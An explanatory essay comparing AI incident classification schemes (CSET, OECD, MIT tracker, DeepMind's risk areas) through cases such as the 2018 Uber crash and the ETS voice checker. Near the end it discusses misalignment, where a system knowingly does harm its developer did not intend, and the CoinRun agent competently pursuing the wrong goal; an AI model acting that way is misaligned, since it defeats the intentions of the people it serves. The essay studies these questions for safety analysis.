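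The crash easily fits CSETv0's robustness definition, because the system operated unsafely in response to something in its environment. The 2021 definition requires abnormal or unexpected inputs, and whether the crash fits it is less clear. Uber allowed testing at night and on city streets. A later count found 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on that stretch of road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number. A person crossing there was fairly ordinary, but the software assigned pedestrians a likely destination only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

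There is also a good case for the specification label. The software followed rules its designers had chosen, including the rule for discarding past positions and the one-second delay. Uber didn't want its cars to hit people, so these rules were a poor stand-in for what it wanted.

The NTSB's official probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, and this fits assurance best. The NTSB also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely reviewing what the remaining operators did, although it had video of them.

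The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reports Uber's statement that its newer software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. Either an attentive operator or the newer software might have saved Herzberg, so the investigation supports all three labels.

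Labelling the incident from press coverage would have been much harder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* page collects 25 reports, whose headlines point to a software bug, a "handoff problem" between car and driver, the television show the operator was watching and the system's failure to account for jaywalkers. An early Quartz report wrongly placed Herzberg at a crosswalk, which matters because the software treated pedestrians near crosswalks differently. The page also shows a single machine-assigned label from MIT's scheme, "Lack of capability or robustness", which leaves out the operator.

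### Accidents with several causes

Some safety researchers would expect a crash like this not to fit a single label. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend studying the properties of a system that make accidents likely instead of looking for a root cause. They draw on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another, because operators can't work out what is happening quickly enough.

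They also describe the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Uber had removed some of its safeguards before the crash. It had taken out the second operator. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, without fully replacing them.

Williams and Yampolskiy propose assessing how quickly an AI system's outputs take effect, how easily people can observe and correct the system, and how much attention they pay to it. They recommend more oversight when outputs take effect very quickly and observation or attention is poor. Someone could have applied this advice to Uber's tests before anyone was hurt, without deciding whether a future crash would count as a robustness or an assurance problem.

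However, an engineer can't work out what to change in the software just from knowing that a system is complex and fast. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and let it brake as hard as permitted to make a collision less severe. Uber also put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and kept Volvo's safety systems available. Checking for robustness, specification and assurance problems would have led investigators to most of these changes.

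But the NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including weak procedures for assessing risk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. CSETv0's field covered only causes "within AI system", so it had no label for either problem.

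## How other classifications sort incidents

CSET's second labelling scheme has no field for robustness, specification or assurance. Other organisations that track incidents mostly record what harm an incident did and to whom. The few schemes that still sort by cause divide causes differently, and none of those described here has a separate category for robustness.

### CSET's harm taxonomy

CSET designed its second scheme after spending about a year labelling the first 100 incidents. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) explain the framework behind it in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*. An event counts as AI harm only if four elements are present: an entity (a person, place or thing), harm or a reasonable chance of harm to that entity, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The harm must have depended on the system's presence or behaviour, though the system need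 not be the only cause. The Uber crash in Tempe meets this definition, but a driverless metro train's collision with a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not, because it happened after staff failed to apply the train's brakes following a maintenance check.

The framework then divides harm into tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, which a third party can verify, and intangible harm, such as bias or a violation of rights. Annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed much of the match. CSET's annotators had to decide whether the referee or the fans had suffered any harm, whereas someone sorting incidents by robustness, specification and assurance would ask why the camera made this mistake.

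Another of Hoffmann and Frase's examples shows that the two questions have little to do with each other. A self-driving car fails to recognise a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The same robustness failure is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and a "harm issue" if the junction is empty, meaning that harm could plausibly occur in future.

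Hoffmann and Frase deliberately did not specify how the AI must be involved. They point out that people can use a working system to do harm or can make mistakes when operating it, and that a system can do harm while functioning as intended.

The closest thing to a robustness label in the AI Incident Database's published field list for this scheme is a field for "abnormal or atypical operational conditions", which annotators usually left blank. Even a completed entry would show only that conditions were unusual, not that they caused the failure. Another field covers the system's tools and methods, with a warning that annotators will probably not have enough information to fill it in.

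CSET applied the scheme to nearly 300 incidents before it stopped labelling in June 2024. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* include counts for industry, autonomy and discrimination. They show, for example, that 21 of 28 incidents in transport and storage met CSET's definition of AI harm, but they do not show how many of the 28 began with an unfamiliar input. CSETv0 no longer appears in the database's *List of taxonomies*, although some of its labels remain on individual incident pages.

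### Six mechanisms of harm

In October 2025, CSET returned to classifying incidents by cause with *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which describes six ways AI leads to harm, three of them intentional. The last column of the table below matches all six to robustness, specification and assurance, which Hoffmann does not do.

| Mechanism | What happens | Nearest category in the three-way split |
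|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | None |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system against the developer's intentions | None |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes or stops what the system does | Robustness, in many cases |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | Robustness or specification |
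| Failures of human oversight | People working with the system fail to catch or overrule its errors | Assurance |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm because of where or how someone deployed it | Specification, in some cases |

This scheme solves one problem with CSET's earlier robustness category, which grouped sabotage with unintended failures. It would classify the case of the insurgents who painted misleading patterns on school buses as an attack, and the case of the taxi that braked for a singer's printed face as an AI failure.

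Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied, then tested them on a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. She linked 89 of the 200 to AI failures, far more than to any other mechanism. From sampling error alone, the share of incidents linked to AI failures in the whole database could be anywhere from about 38% to 51%. She gives no rate of agreement between annotators.

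Reading the 89 as robustness failures, or comparing them with the 35 robustness labels in CSETv0, would be a mistake. One of Hoffmann's examples of an AI failure is an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. It handled diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of people in the programme. Both conditions are to be expected among people who need care at home. Hoffmann takes the high total as a sign that organisations keep deploying AI for jobs it can't yet do reliably, which is a much broader problem than trouble with unfamiliar inputs.

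In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm. A news report about a fake pornographic image, for instance, may not identify the model that produced it. The three-way split was made for accidents and has no category for misuse or for systems built to do harm, so these incidents alone would leave close to a quarter of the sample unclassified. This mattered less in 2021, before image and text generators were in wide use.

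Hoffmann acknowledges several limits of the scheme. More than one mechanism can operate at once, so the totals add up to more than 200. Intention is a matter of degree, and some developers are reckless without wanting to hurt anyone. When a case could be either harm by design or integration harm, she assumed the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. The database probably has too few cases of integration harm, which is less newsworthy, and it misses gradual effects such as the damage that relying on AI may do to education.

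### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, tracks incidents on a much larger scale. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, so an incident need not involve a malfunction. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

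The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to sort incidents. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, identifies the incidents and hazards among the rest. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common classification. A third model, o3-mini, uses the top three articles to write a summary and fill in details such as the type of harm. The OECD's page gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards this process finds, about 10 and about 30 a day. In late June 2026, the monitor contained about 16,100 of them.

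"Robustness & digital security" does appear on many entries, but as one of the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI, alongside fairness, accountability and others. The label marks events that bear on that principle, whether or not anything failed. In June 2026 it was on an entry about Japan's defence ministry considering a command system made by Palantir, an American software company. According to the entry, no harm or malfunction had been reported. The label was also on a case in Vietnam in which thieves used AI to fool banks' face checks and took over more than 1,000 accounts. The thieves' software worked as they intended, though the banks' checks were arguably not robust. Counting these labels would show how often news about AI touches on robustness or security, rather than how many robustness failures occurred.

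Some entries are wrong. One that the monitor classes as an incident describes the use of AI to protect women cricketers from online abuse. The software removed nearly 60,000 abusive comments, and the entry mentions no harm that it caused. The OECD warns that the data may contain errors and that it does not check the news reports independently. Occasional mistakes matter less when the monitor is used to follow what the press covers. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it this way, sorting reports into 14 themes such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks.

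The OECD also wants people to submit incidents directly. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29, seven of them mandatory, choosing questions that appeared in at least three of the sources or added something essential. An annex classifies the possible links between an AI system and an incident, but Perset and colleagues suggest that additional guidelines could cover information about causes, which policymakers might request from "specific actors with privileged access". Leaving causes to these actors is sensible, since outsiders can seldom establish a technical cause.

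### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories to incidents in the AI Incident Database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the tracker sends two requests per incident to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet, one to summarise the incident, identify the harms and assign the risk categories, and another to rate how severe each harm was. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels of severity. The original ten types are based on CSET's taxonomy, so CSET's categories of harm remain in use although its annotators have stopped work.

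A robustness failure would most naturally go under "Lack of capability or robustness", one of 23 subdomains of risk. This category includes systems that never worked well, in addition to those that fail only in unfamiliar conditions. Its share of incidents is therefore at best an upper limit on the robustness failures placed there, and it omits any that the model classifies elsewhere.

The tracker's makers report that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and say that an article with the details is forthcoming. That is encouraging, but matching experts is not a demanding standard for a category they often disagree about. The labels can also change. In the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 162*, an earlier Spanish copy of the page on a faulty voice checker, the tool's labels attribute the incident to a human and classify the outcome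 as intentional. On the current English page, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 162*, they attribute it to the AI and classify the outcome as unintentional. Both pages rely on the same single BBC article. The makers have revised the tool repeatedly, so the new labels may well be better, but a count of intentional incidents would have changed without any new information about what happened.

### DeepMind's risk areas

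In April 2025 DeepMind, whose researchers had proposed the three research areas in 2018, published a plan built on a different division. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, deal with artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that at least matches very skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are concerned with harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, but say that their four areas apply to AI in general:

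- misuse, where a user tells the system to do harm against the developer's wishes;
- misalignment, where the system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing that it will;
- structural risks, which arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and which changing any one of them would not have prevented.

Most robustness failures would count as mistakes. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. If the agent had known that the line would burn out and that its developer would object, the same power cut would count as misalignment. A news report would describe the burnt line and the power cut in either case. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need evidence of what the system had represented internally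 or written in its reasoning, which incident reports seldom contain.

The definition of knowledge makes this harder still. Shah, Irpan and colleagues use the word so broadly that misalignment includes a model's learned "instinctive" biases and cases where training has convinced a model that a harmful action is good. By this definition, Amazon's hiring tool, which marked down women's résumés, might be misaligned, although few people would say that it knew what it was doing. The CoinRun agent that ran skilfully past the coin is just as hard to classify. The R and R* test classed its failure as a robustness problem, but its competent pursuit of the wrong goal looks more like misalignment than a mistake.

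These faults would be serious in a scheme for labelling incidents, but DeepMind's researchers were grouping risks by what would reduce them. They state that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. Robustness remains a research goal in the plan, because "robust training" is one of the proposed defences against misalignment. The researchers leave mistakes out of the paper's scope, arguing that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. Leike and colleagues also gave robustness problems lower priority in 2017, though for a different reason.

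### Two incidents under every scheme

Two of Hoffmann's examples illustrate these differences. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat an English test for others. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. ETS declared a result invalid only if two staff members agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deporting people. In the other example, Starbucks used software to assign shifts according to predicted customer numbers. This saved the company money, but workers' shifts changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically.

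The MIT labels come from the current page on the voice checker and from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 10*, on Starbucks. An asterisk marks a label inferred from a scheme's definitions because no published label was available.

| Scheme | Voice checker | Starbucks scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way split | Assurance\*; possibly robustness or specification\* | Specification\*, depending on whose intentions count |
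| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Violation of rights\*; financial loss\* | None of CSET's priority intangible harms; financial loss\* |
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | Failure of human oversight | Integration harm |
| OECD monitor | Incident\* | Incident\* |
| MIT tracker | Lack of capability or robustness; caused by AI; unintentional | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality; caused by AI; intentional |
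| Risk areas of Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Mistake\* | Mistake or structural risk\* |

Assurance is the easiest label to defend for the voice checker. When software flags 97% of recordings, a flag is almost worthless as evidence of cheating. Even if the software caught every cheat, a flag could raise the probability that a given person had cheated only from, say, 10% to 10.3% (10 ÷ 0.97). Anyone at ETS who had looked at the overall rate could have seen this without understanding the software. The reason it flagged so many people is much harder to identify. The recordings may have differed from its training data, someone may have set the threshold for a match too low, or the method may never have worked. Only a difference from the training data would clearly be a robustness failure, and the label "Lack of capability or robustness" does not distinguish that from a method that never worked.

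Whether the Starbucks case was a specification failure depends on what the company wanted. If it wanted only the cheapest possible staffing, the software worked as intended and there was no specification failure in the 2021 sense, which refers to the designer's or operator's intentions. An executive did urge managers in a memo to improve workers' schedules, but that was the week *The New York Times* was preparing to publish its story, so the memo is weak evidence of what Starbucks had wanted earlier. CSETv0's looser definition also covered the intentions of "others", which could include the workers. Hoffmann can classify the case as integration harm without settling the question, because that requires only that the system functioned and that its use did unintended harm. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy lists "underspecification" as a known technical failure on an earlier copy of the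 AI Incident Database's *Incident 10*.

The MIT tracker's label for the voice checker describes what was wrong with the system, while its label for Starbucks describes what happened to the workers. The Starbucks label has also changed. In an earlier copy of the AI Incident Database's Starbucks page, it was loss of human agency and autonomy, and the outcome was listed as unintentional. When one main label has to cover both cause and consequence, a robustness failure that led to a discriminatory arrest could easily be filed under discrimination.

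CSET's harm taxonomy and the OECD's monitor are compatible with the three-way split, because an incident can be both a financial loss and a robustness failure. The MIT tracker is an alternative to the split only in the part of its scheme that deals with system failures. Hoffmann's mechanisms and DeepMind's risk areas are more direct alternatives, since they also explain how harm comes about. Hoffmann's mechanisms are easier to apply to press reports than DeepMind's risk areas, because a labeller must judge whether the system failed, but not whether it would have worked on more familiar inputs.
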